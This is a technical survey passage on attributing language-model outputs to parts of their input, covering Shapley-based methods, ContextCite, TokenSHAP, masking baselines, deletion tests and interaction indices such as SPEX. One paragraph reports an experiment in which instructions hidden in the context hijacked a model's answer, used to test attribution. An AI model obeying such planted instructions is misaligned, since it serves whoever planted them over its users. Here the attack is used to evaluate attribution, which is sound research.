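| | 4 units | 20 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 21 | 1,001 |
| Exact Shapley values | 16 | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders | at most 16 | at most 1,902 | at most 99,902 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | at most 16 | at most 2,002 | at most 2,002 |

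Four units have only 16 coalitions, so sampling is unnecessary. With 1,000 units, KernelSHAP would get only two observations per score from 2,000 coalitions, and its estimates would be noisy unless few units matter. The compute per run also depends on the measure. Scoring a fixed answer takes one forward pass, but a similarity measure needs a new answer, which the model normally generates one token at a time.

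### A sparse fit to random deletions

Usually only a few units matter, and *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this to reduce the number of runs. Each run deletes a random subset of the context's sentences, half of them on average, and records the probability p of the original answer. The method converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fits a linear model with one weight per sentence, which serves as that sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 of these runs were enough, where occlusion would need 99.

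These weights would be Banzhaf values if the fit had no penalty and the sample included every subset of sentences, because each subset is equally likely to be drawn. They are not Shapley values, which equal Banzhaf values in the Oslo example but differ from them when three or more units interact.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarisation datasets. In one test, they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. In the other, they deleted random sets of sentences and checked whether the scores ranked the effects correctly. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat occlusion, attention weights, gradients and embedding similarity. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly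 on Phi-3-mini.

Both tests favour a method fitted to the effects of deletions. A separate experiment avoids this advantage because the correct attribution was known in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context that hijacked the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. The main inconvenience of ContextCite is that it needs new deletions and a new fit for every example, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out.

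Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, avoid the repeated runs by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. They store each context token with an embedding of the words before it. To explain an answer token, they look up the stored entries whose preceding words are most similar to the text before the answer token. A coalition is worth 1 if its nearest entries predict the right token and 0 otherwise. Fast algorithms can compute exact Shapley values for nearest-neighbour predictors like this one.

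The scores are exact for the stand-in, which is not the model that wrote the answer. A context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token, so an instruction such as "reply with the older name" could determine the answer and get no credit.

In tests, TokenShapley was good at finding where an answer appears in the context, but ContextCite was better at finding what the model relied on. On QuoteSum, where people had marked the passage behind each short answer, TokenShapley found the right passage for 92.5% of 1,319 examples with Llama-3, while a method that compares internal states did so for 83.9%. On Natural Questions, with the human-labelled answer text as the target, TokenShapley's F1 score was 0.417, just ahead of ContextCite's 0.412 with 256 deletions. But when Xiao and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences from news articles, the log-probability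 of Llama-3's summary fell by 1.01 using TokenShapley's scores and by 1.38 using ContextCite's scores with 64 deletions.

### Scores from changes in the wording

TokenSHAP was an early attempt to score the tokens of a prompt using only the text of the model's answers. Horovicz and Goldshmidt describe it as Monte Carlo estimation of Shapley values, which uses random samples, but their pseudocode is slightly different. It collects every prompt with one token missing, adds a random sample of other subsets, and scores each token by the average similarity with the token present minus the average with it absent. If the sample includes all subsets, this difference is the Banzhaf value. The user sets the sample size as a share of all subsets, so the number of runs still grows exponentially with prompt length. Sampling 10% of the subsets of a 20-token prompt takes more than 100,000 runs.

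The TokenSHAP paper tests its method by inserting random words into ordinary prompts and checking whether they score lower than the real words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for a language model prompted to rate the words, and 0.017 for randomly assigned scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so a gap of 0.033 is weak evidence for the method. The test also assumes that the inserted words didn't affect the models' answers, which may not be true.

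Vitale and colleagues fixed this in their tests of FeatureSHAP, which applies the same approach to larger units. They inserted an irrelevant sentence and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed identical. The scores in each prompt add up to 1. In code generation, FeatureSHAP gave the irrelevant sentence an average score of 0.010 to 0.029 across four models, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for TokenSHAP.

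This selection may have determined much of the result. Vitale and colleagues report a sampling share of zero, which leaves only the prompts with one unit missing and makes the method a form of occlusion. Removing the inserted sentence then restores the original prompt, and the selection guarantees that the output doesn't change. But they also say they excluded prompts with more than 12 units because exact Shapley values would take too much computation. If they used exact values in these tests, a low score is more informative, because it also reflects the sentence's effect on heavily shortened prompts.

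In a harder test, the prompt included a requirement from a different programming task. For GPT-4.1-nano's generated code, FeatureSHAP gave this requirement an average score of 0.025, and GPT-5-mini, which only read the prompt and output and assigned scores, gave it 0.014. The difference was not statistically significant. A method can evidently find text that doesn't belong without deleting parts of the prompt, so finding it is weak evidence that the method ranks the relevant parts correctly.

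Vitale and colleagues also showed six explanations to 37 people, mostly students and software professionals. The median rating was 4 out of 5, both for usefulness and for whether the explanations highlighted the important parts. The participants could not see the model's workings, so their ratings measure whether the scores looked plausible. The savings are clearer, since in code generation FeatureSHAP needed about seven altered prompts per explanation and TokenSHAP about 142, which reduced the price with GPT-4.1-nano from $0.015 to $0.002.

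### Long documents

A hierarchy can combine the lower compute of scoring large units with the detail of scoring small ones. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) first scores whole documents, then the sentences in documents that pass a threshold, and finally the words in the best sentences. Words in documents that miss the threshold never get a score.

Storing answers also makes each run faster. Different coalitions often lead to the same few answers, so the program stores those it has seen and checks in one pass whether the model would produce one of them again. It generates token by token only when the answer is new. For ten documents and 100 random orders, ordinary permutation sampling took 20.3 hours per question on the language model T5-XXL. The hierarchy cut this to about two hours, and the stored answers cut it to 1.1 hours. On the smaller T5-large, the time fell from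 12.3 hours to 10 minutes.

A third model, T5-FiD, encodes each passage separately. Removing one passage leaves the encodings of the others unchanged, so they can be reused, and scoring the documents took only 8.5 seconds. This shortcut doesn't directly carry over to the usual transformer that reads its whole prompt as one sequence, because removing a document changes how the model processes everything after it.

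Enouen and colleagues could not know the possible answers in advance. They therefore credit a unit for every answer that becomes more likely when the unit is added, and ignore answers that become less likely. This removes the need to name a target answer, but the scores can add up to more than the total effect.

They tested whether the scores were useful by re-ranking search results by score and measuring how often the top documents included a relevant one. The table gives the area under the recall curve. The 10% Banzhaf version keeps each document with 10% probability.

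| Ranking | Natural Questions | MIRACL, original labels | MIRACL, extended labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 84.23 | 80.18 | 84.53 |
| Shapley scores | 88.53 | 77.33 | 86.43 |
| Banzhaf scores, 10% | 88.74 | 82.38 | 86.53 |
| Attention weights | 88.35 | 78.27 | 84.30 |

Shapley scores improved the ranking on Natural Questions but made it worse on MIRACL's original labels. Enouen and colleagues blame the labels, which cover only ten passages per question, and the ranking did improve after they used T5-XXL's answers to label more passages. Banzhaf scores did best in every column, perhaps because small coalitions show a document's effect without the rest. On Natural Questions, attention weights did nearly as well as Shapley or Banzhaf scores, and they require no deletions.

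### When the model samples its answers

Chatbots usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this randomness affects the Shapley axioms when v is the similarity between two sampled answers.

With two units, a and b, the Shapley value of a includes +½v({a}) and the Shapley value of b includes −½v({a}). These terms cancel when the scores are added, which is why the scores satisfy efficiency, meaning that they add up to the total. If the program queries the model again each time it needs v({a}), the two values come from different answers and don't cancel, so the scores from a single run usually won't add up to the total.

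Naudot and colleagues note that averaging several answers per coalition doesn't restore efficiency. This is true of any single run, but the error is noise, not bias. Each new draw for a coalition has the same expected value, so the terms cancel in expectation and the scores add up to the expected total. The gap in a single run shrinks as the number of draws grows, and if the noise is symmetric, the scores are as likely to overshoot as to undershoot.

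Caching removes the gap by storing one result per coalition and reusing it wherever that coalition appears. The scores are then exact Shapley values of the stored game. Caching also reduces the number of model runs from n × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 64 to 16 with four units. But an unusual answer stays in the cache and affects every score that uses it, so individual scores can still change from one run of the program to the next, even though their total is right. Measuring the log-probability of a fixed answer avoids the problem because it requires no sampling.

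The sliding-window alternative takes less compute but causes errors that more draws can't fix. It computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring units at a time, keeping everything outside the window in the prompt. The window then moves along by one unit, and each unit's scores are averaged across the windows that contain it. Twenty units and a window of three take 144 runs, from 18 window positions with 8 subsets each.

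In the Oslo example, a window of two gives A, B, C and D the scores 3, 1, −1 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 4, so efficiency fails. Sentence B loses half its credit because it is in two windows, and it looks redundant in the window that doesn't include A. Symmetry fails for the same reason. If A and B were worth the same, A would still get twice as much as B because A is at the edge of the prompt. If another sentence separated them, they would never share a window, and both would get their occlusion scores. This method therefore misses a fact that a long document repeats many pages apart.

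Naudot and colleagues compared the methods on prompts that list a patient's symptoms, using gpt-4.1-mini with a little randomness. The cached scores stayed closest to the uncached Shapley values, occlusion fluctuated most, and a window of three was in between. The uncached values used as the standard also contained sampling noise, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Reasoning traces

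Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Regenerating that chain for every coalition takes a lot of compute, so AttriCoT, a method by Wei and colleagues, keeps the original text fixed. It deletes one sentence or step at a time, runs a single forward pass over what remains, and measures the change in log-probability of each later sentence or step. Scoring the whole chain takes one pass per deletion, plus one for the original text. In the basic version, the scores are essentially occlusion scores.

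They tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets. For each step, they deleted up to 20% of the preceding units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the step's log-probability fell. On the GSM8K mathematics problems with the model DS-Llama-8B, the area under the resulting curve was 231 for AttriCoT, 196 for the closest earlier method and 136 for the best ranking of steps by a language model. AttriCoT scored higher than the earlier method in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. However, the test uses the same log-probability as AttriCoT, while the earlier method measures changes in the model's whole distribution over next tokens.

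The scores also show that the early steps of a trace depend heavily on the question and later steps depend on it less, until the dependence rises again somewhere past the middle. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer they have reached, but have not yet tested this.

Reasoning traces often repeat themselves. When a trace states a result twice, the two copies act like the OR game, so occlusion may give neither much credit. Wei and colleagues also tried deleting random pairs of units as well as single ones, which raised the score on GSM8K only from 231 to 232. That doesn't rule out widespread repetition, because a random pair from a long trace will rarely contain two copies of the same result. Because the method keeps the later text fixed, the scores show how the steps of this trace depend on one another, but the model might have reached the same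 answer by another route if a step had been missing.

Another shortcut is to add the segments in their written order, make the model answer after each one, and credit the segment with the change in the probability of the correct answer. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) rejects this because it undervalues segments that help indirectly, such as those that work out what the problem means or explore an approach that fails. The method is equivalent to permutation sampling with one fixed order, so when a segment is useful only in combination with a later one, the later segment gets all the credit.

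## Choosing what stands in for a removed token

An analyst can remove a token by deleting it, as ContextCite does, or by replacing it with something else. Some of these options give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data.

### Removing a "not"

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film is not good" as negative, and an analyst wants to score the word "not".

| Replacement | What the model receives | What the score for "not" measures |
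|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The film is good | The difference from the opposite claim |
| Mask or padding token | The film is (mask) good | The difference from a sentence with a marker in that position |
| Zero embedding | The film is (0, 0, …, 0) good | The difference from a vector that no word has |
| Blocked attention | The film is not good, but no other token can read "not" | The effect of the information that other tokens take from "not" |
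| Sampled substitutes | The film is very good, quite good, not good, and so on | The difference from the words that usually appear there |

Deletion shifts every later token one position earlier and often breaks the grammar. In this example, it leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. If the analyst deletes part of a word and runs the tokeniser again, the remaining letters may form different tokens. Training data includes ungrammatical text, but seldom text with half its words missing.

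Replacing a removed token with a mask token keeps the other tokens in their positions. BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, was initially trained on text in which mask tokens covered about 15% of the text. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns BERT into a classifier for a specific task, normally includes none. Models trained only to predict the next token usually have no trained mask token. Padding tokens fill out the shorter texts in a batch, but models normally ignore them, so they aren't trained to process one in mid-sentence. A zero embedding also keeps the positions, but it matches no token in the vocabulary.

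Blocking attention sets the attention weights on "not" to zero, and the weights on the other tokens grow to make up the difference. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues remove tokens this way. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does the same in its tests, because deletion would shift positions and require tokenising the text again. The remaining tokens keep their position numbers, which leaves a gap where "not" was. Models may have learned to ignore padding at the end of a text, but gaps in the middle of a sentence are rare.

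The analyst can also sample substitutes for the removed word from a second language model, given the rest of the sentence. The text stays grammatical and close to the training data, though a substitute may take more tokens than the original word. The analyst then averages the classifier's output over the substitutes, weighted by their probability, following the conditional rule from tabular data.

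Some invented numbers show how much the scores can differ. Say the classifier gives the review a 0.95 probability of being negative, and "The film is good" a probability of 0.03. Deletion then gives "not" a score of 0.92. Suppose the second model proposes "very" half the time, "quite" 20% of the time and "not" 30% of the time, and the classifier's outputs for these are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.95. The average is 0.315, so the score falls to about 0.64. In general, if the second model gives the original word a probability of p,

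score = (1 − p) × (output with the original word − average output with the other words)

If the review said "The film is not good at all", the second model might give "not" a probability of 98%. With the same classifier outputs, the score for "not" would be only about 0.02, even though the classifier depends on the word as much as before.

### Input marginalisation

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) extended the sampling approach to text classifiers in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. In one example, a sentiment classifier rated the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token reduced this to 0.890, a large drop for a punctuation mark, while replacing it with the word "a" reduced it only to 0.977. They concluded that the padding token had lowered the model's confidence because it was unfamiliar,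 which would make unimportant tokens look important.

Input marginalisation uses BERT to propose substitutes for the removed token. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, and each one requires another run of the classifier. Ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.00001 left 791 on average, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary.

Words that people had tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with input marginalisation and 0.175 with padding. Kim and colleagues took this as evidence for their method. However, many neutral words, such as "of" and "the", are easy to guess from context, and the formula above gives any easily guessed word a low score.

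Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this flaw in *Double Trouble* with a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons". BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 there, so the word's attribution score is almost zero. The score stayed near zero in all three trials in which they replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random ones. This affects many words, since BERT correctly guessed the missing word 49% to 65% of the time on their three datasets.

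Pham and colleagues also questioned whether removing one word creates a serious problem. Deleting a single token reduced their classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does, reduced it by 16 to 26 points. Part of the larger drop must come from the loss of real information, but replacing the tokens LIME deletes with BERT's suggestions slightly improved LIME's scores in tests that retrained the classifier.

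Occlusion is less exposed to this problem than the Shapley value because it removes one token at a time. The Shapley value weights every coalition size equally, so about half its weight falls on texts with more than half the tokens missing.

### How unfamiliar the inputs are

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five replacements. They trained ten classifiers each from BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews, and the task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. The same tokens were missing in every condition, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement.

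Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. The better of the two beat the third-best replacement by up to 5.5 points. With BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens. Sampled substitutes produce the most natural text but were often more than 10 points worse than the best method, possibly because BERT fills the gaps with fluent text that supports a different label when most words are missing. In that case, the drop in accuracy reflects misleading content as well as unfamiliar input.

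Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs are a problem even when the analyst wants to explain one particular model, because people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data. They imagine a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so every score depends on the model's output for an input it never saw in training. That output depends largely on design choices and random initialization. They reject the common objection that unfamiliar inputs make it unclear what caused the output to change, since the analyst caused the change by replacing the tokens.

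### Training models on masked text

To fix this, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on such inputs. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacements almost disappeared.

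Training on masked text also changed the results of explanation tests. One test looks for a small set of tokens that keeps the model confident in its original answer. On SNLI, a random search found sets that made the ordinary models 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. For the models trained on masked text, the best sets it found lowered confidence by 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easy to find fragments that push a model's confidence to an extreme, so the ordinary models' better results were partly an artefact of the replacement.

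Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked between 0% and 100% of the tokens in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. Across 16 classification datasets, this didn't reduce accuracy on unmasked text. When every token was masked, ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the models trained on masked text did at least as well as that. Only the models trained on masked text consistently passed a check that compared internal activations on masked test data with those on masked validation data.

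Training a classifier on masked text makes masked inputs familiar to it, but also affects what the scores mean. Because the classifier learns to predict the label from the remaining words, it should learn to infer missing words from context. Given "The film is (mask) good at all", it may still infer the negation, so "not" would get little credit, as with sampled substitutes.

Diffusion language models, a newer kind, get this training from the start because they learn to restore text in which mask tokens have replaced some of the words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained one with eight billion parameters, Steerling-8B. Each block of text in a training example had its own random share of masked tokens, from none to all, so the model often read partly masked context. They describe the mask token as a learned representation of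 "no information at this position", and say that zero embeddings and padding tokens have no such learned meaning in ordinary next-token models.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scores prompt tokens using integrated gradients, with a fully masked prompt as the baseline. The token scores therefore add up to the effect of replacing the masks with the prompt. Both ends of the path resemble the model's training inputs. The points between them do so less closely, because they mix each word's embedding with that of the mask, and training used only whole tokens. Replacing tokens with masks outright would avoid such mixtures.

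Some uses of a mask token lack this justification. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with a mask token and describes this as removing their meaning without creating unfamiliar inputs. That is plausible only if the model learned during training to treat the token as missing text. For next-token models, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest further training with random masks in the input, or telling an instruction-following model that parts of the text are redacted.

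### When masking changes the tokens

Masking can also alter parts of the input that the analyst meant to keep. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a clear case in classifiers that decide whether a stretch of 512 DNA letters contains a binding site for a particular protein. The standard way to remove a letter is to replace it with N, the code for an unknown letter.

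One model, HyenaDNA, uses one token per letter, so masking leaves the number of tokens at 513. The other, DNABERT-2, merges common strings of letters into longer tokens, as language models do, and each N can break up one of these strings. The table gives DNABERT-2's token count, averaged over 20 random sequences.

| Letters masked | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 tokens | 111.5 | 142.3 | 186.2 | 253.1 | 445.9 |

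A deletion curve, which plots the output as more of the input is removed, therefore measures different things in the two models. For HyenaDNA it measures the response to missing letters, and for DNABERT-2 it also includes the response to the remaining letters being split into different tokens. Han and Kim recommend stating the unit of masking whenever a comparison involves different tokenisers. The same problem would arise in a prompt if letters were overwritten with underscores before tokenisation, but not if whole tokens were replaced afterwards.

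Han and Kim also tested whether the classifier scores a fully masked sequence as empty. For the protein CTCF, the fully masked sequence scored 0.596, which still counts as a binding site. As masking increased, the score fell from 0.676 to 0.555, rose to 0.767 with a quarter of the letters masked, and then declined again. For another protein, TBP, the fully masked sequence scored a more reasonable 0.187, but a random DNA sequence scored 0.983, higher than the real binding sites. Random letters would have been a better baseline than masking for CTCF, where they scored 0.303, but a much worse one for TBP. The check takes one model run, and Han and Kim recommend reporting its result before showing any deletion curve.

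### Tests that reuse the replacement

Researchers often judge attribution scores with deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test removes tokens in order, starting with the highest score, and measures how fast the output falls. An insertion test puts them back in the same order and measures how fast the output recovers.

These tests favour scores computed with the same replacement that the test uses. Occlusion gives its highest score to the token whose removal lowers the output most. If the test removes tokens in the same way and measures the same output, no other method can produce a larger drop at the first step. Later steps test whether the effects of removing single tokens predict the effect of removing several, but no step tests whether the replacement was a good one.

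Kim and colleagues compared their method, input marginalisation, with replacing tokens by padding or unknown-word tokens. Their deletion test filled the gaps with BERT's suggestions, and input marginalisation performed best. Pham and colleagues reproduced that result, then added scores based on plain deletion and a second test that also used plain deletion. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better. The e-SNLI dataset is SNLI with human explanations added.

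| Dataset | Replacement in the test | Input marginalisation | Padding | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT's suggestion | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | BERT's suggestion | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

Each method did better than the other on the test that used its own replacement. Pham and colleagues then removed the top-scoring 10% of words from the SST-2 reviews and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with deletion scores and to 76.2% with input marginalisation, but only to 89.2% when they removed random words instead. Both methods therefore find important words. The 1.6-point difference between them was significant in this comparison, but not in five others where they removed more words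 or used BERT to fill the gaps.

The overlap between a method and its test can be less obvious. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the image and text tokens of a prompt for models that read both. The method ranks the tokens using the model's internal signals, then rescales the image scores according to how much the answer's log-probability falls when padding replaces all the image tokens, all the text tokens or both. The paper's deletion test also uses padding to remove question tokens, which may help the method when image and text tokens are ranked together. The shared padding can't explain the method's lead in tests on image tokens alone, because multiplying all the image scores by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. On one benchmark, the area under the deletion curve for images was 0.352, against 0.384 for the best competitor.

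*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only under identical replacements. This is necessary because curves from different replacements aren't comparable, but a method may still have an advantage if its scores were computed with the replacement used in the test. Training the model on masked text doesn't remove that advantage. In the tests by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, the model had been trained this way, and the area between the curves for random and score-based masking on SST-2 was 51.6 for occlusion and 31.8 for integrated gradients. Occlusion had also used the masks to compute its scores.

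A fairer test would evaluate every method with each of several replacements, including some that none of the methods used. If one method performs best with all of them, its scores probably reflect something about the model. The analyst should also compare each curve with one that uses the same replacement but removes tokens in random order, because some replacements lower the output whichever tokens are removed. The scores should be recomputed after each removal, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar do, in case the text repeats a fact.

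Retraining avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it takes a lot of computation and tests a new model instead of the one the scores describe. Planting an instruction in the prompt, as in the ContextCite experiment, avoids both problems.

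## Finding tokens that act in combination

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) shows that when a sentiment classifier rates the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score one token at a time give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. The praise comes from the double negative, but the scores make each word look positive on its own.

In an example of how this happens, the players are "never", "fails" and "impress", and the rest of the sentence stays in place. The table gives invented values for v, the classifier's logit for a positive review.

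| None | never | fails | impress | never, fails | never, impress | fails, impress | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Each word has a Shapley value of 1, so "never" and "fails" get as much credit as "impress", even though adding only one of them to "impress" makes the review negative.

### Scores for groups

The Möbius coefficient of a group, which economists call its Harsanyi dividend, measures what the group adds beyond all the smaller groups inside it:

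a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, and |S| is the number of players in S. For a pair, the coefficient is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). "Never" and "fails" have a coefficient of 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4, so together they raise the logit by 4 more than the sum of their separate effects. The three words together have a coefficient of 3.

The coefficients of all the groups inside a coalition sum to v for that coalition, so the full set of coefficients loses no information. The Shapley value divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. For "never" this gives −1 + 4/2 − 2/2 + 3/3 = 1, which hides the large pair effect. The pair coefficient also distinguishes the three two-player games that have identical Shapley values, since it is −1 in the OR game, 1 in the AND game and 0 in the Sum game.

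There are as many Möbius coefficients as coalitions, though, so an analyst who wants a short explanation might stop at pairs. The analyst must then decide what to do with the effects of larger groups. Three other indices differ in how they treat these effects.

The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's joint effect over the contexts in which the pair might arrive:

I({i, j}) = Σ t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! × [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)]

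Here T is any coalition without i and j, and t is its size. With three players, T is either empty or contains the third player, and each case has weight 1/2. The joint effect of "never" and "fails" is 4 without "impress" and 7 with it, so their index is 5.5.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that these scores don't add up to the total effect. If n players produce 1 only when all are present, the pair scores add up to n/2. Their Shapley-Taylor index keeps the Möbius coefficients of groups below a chosen maximum size and divides the effect of each larger group equally among the maximum-size groups inside it. With a maximum size of two, the three-word effect of 3 adds 1 to each pair.

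*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) starts from the regression that KernelSHAP uses and adds a term for every group up to the maximum size, keeping the same weights on coalitions. The fit must match v(∅) and v(N) exactly, so the scores again add up to the total effect.

| | Möbius | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, pairs | Faith-Shap, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
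| fails | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| impress | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| never, fails | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| never, impress | −2 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| fails, impress | −2 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Total | 3 | 10.5 | 3 | 3 |

All four indices detect the double negative. Their other results differ because the Shapley axioms, when extended to groups, no longer determine a single index. Each index therefore needs an extra condition, which has awkward consequences.

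Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with eleven people who each contribute 1 to a task, provided at least two of them take part. Friction subtracts 0.2 for every pair, so the whole team produces 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, because nobody produces anything alone and the total is zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the true values of 1 and −0.2.

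Faith-Shap does worse on the game in which any two of three players are enough. Two players need each other when the third is absent (an effect of 1) and duplicate each other when the third is present (an effect of −1). These effects cancel, so Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index both give every pair zero. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to 100 film reviews and a small neural network. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation had an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in output. The number of model runs needed to compute the index exactly doubles with each extra word, so they first used integrated gradients to select a few influential words. This selection could miss words that matter only in combination.

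### How SPEX searches for groups

A text of 1,000 words contains more than eight trillion groups of five words. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that only a few groups are important, which lets it find them without listing every group.

The first step is to write v as a sum of parity functions. The parity function of a group T is 1 when a coalition contains an even number of T's members and −1 when it contains an odd number:

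v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

The coefficient F(T) is the average of v(S) × (−1)^|S ∩ T| over all coalitions S. In the three-word game, the pair "never" and "fails" has a coefficient of 11/8, and no other coefficient exceeds 3/8 in absolute value. The best model with only single-word terms has an R² of 0.17, and adding this pair raises it to 0.93.

Möbius coefficients would also show the pair, but they are harder to estimate from noisy outputs. The coefficient for five tokens adds and subtracts 32 values of v at full weight, so small errors accumulate. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on Möbius coefficients failed in practice for this reason. Parity coefficients average the errors instead.

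Several experiments support the assumption that few interactions matter. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced language models' outputs on masked inputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern across several models and datasets. The first check covers every possible masked input, which is practical only with few units, so it is better evidence about short inputs than about long ones.

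The second step is to choose the masks. With eight on/off switches, for example, there are 256 possible settings, and each setting defines one mask. SPEX links each word to a random selection of switches and keeps the word when an odd number of its switches are on. Many parity functions are identical on these 256 masks, so the outputs yield only 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of all the groups that share a parity function. If about a hundred coefficients are large, many of the totals contain exactly one of them.

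To work out which group produced each large total, SPEX then repeats the 256 runs with a chosen set of words flipped, so that present words become absent and absent words present. The sign of F(T) reverses if the flipped set contains an odd number of T's members, so each repeat shows whether that number is odd or even. For example, flipping only "never" reverses the sign for the pair "never" and "fails", but flipping both words does not.

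Flipping one word at a time would identify the group but would take one repeat per word. SPEX chooses its flips with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. For groups of up to five words in a text of n words, this takes about 5 × log₂ n flips, or roughly 50 when n is 1,000. A standard decoding algorithm recovers the group from the pattern of signs.

Small coefficients in the same total can make some signs wrong. The basic decoder is guaranteed to succeed if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can therefore tolerate three errors for a pair but none for a group of five. SPEX uses a refined version that also takes into account how clear each sign is.

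SPEX uses three independent sets of links between words and switches. When it finds a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the matching totals in all three sets. This can leave only one large coefficient in a total, so SPEX keeps searching until it finds nothing new. For inputs of 974 to 1,992 words, the full design takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs. The masks don't depend on earlier outputs, so all the runs can happen in parallel.

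### What SPEX finds in text

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with DistilBERT, a small classifier, on 160 film reviews, and with Llama-3.2-3B on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic based on a paragraph. The table shows how well each surrogate fits, measured by R² on 10,000 random masks per example. The additive column shows the better result from LIME and a regression that estimates Banzhaf values.

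| Dataset and unit | Units per input | SPEX | Additive | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, words | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Reviews, words | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, words | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

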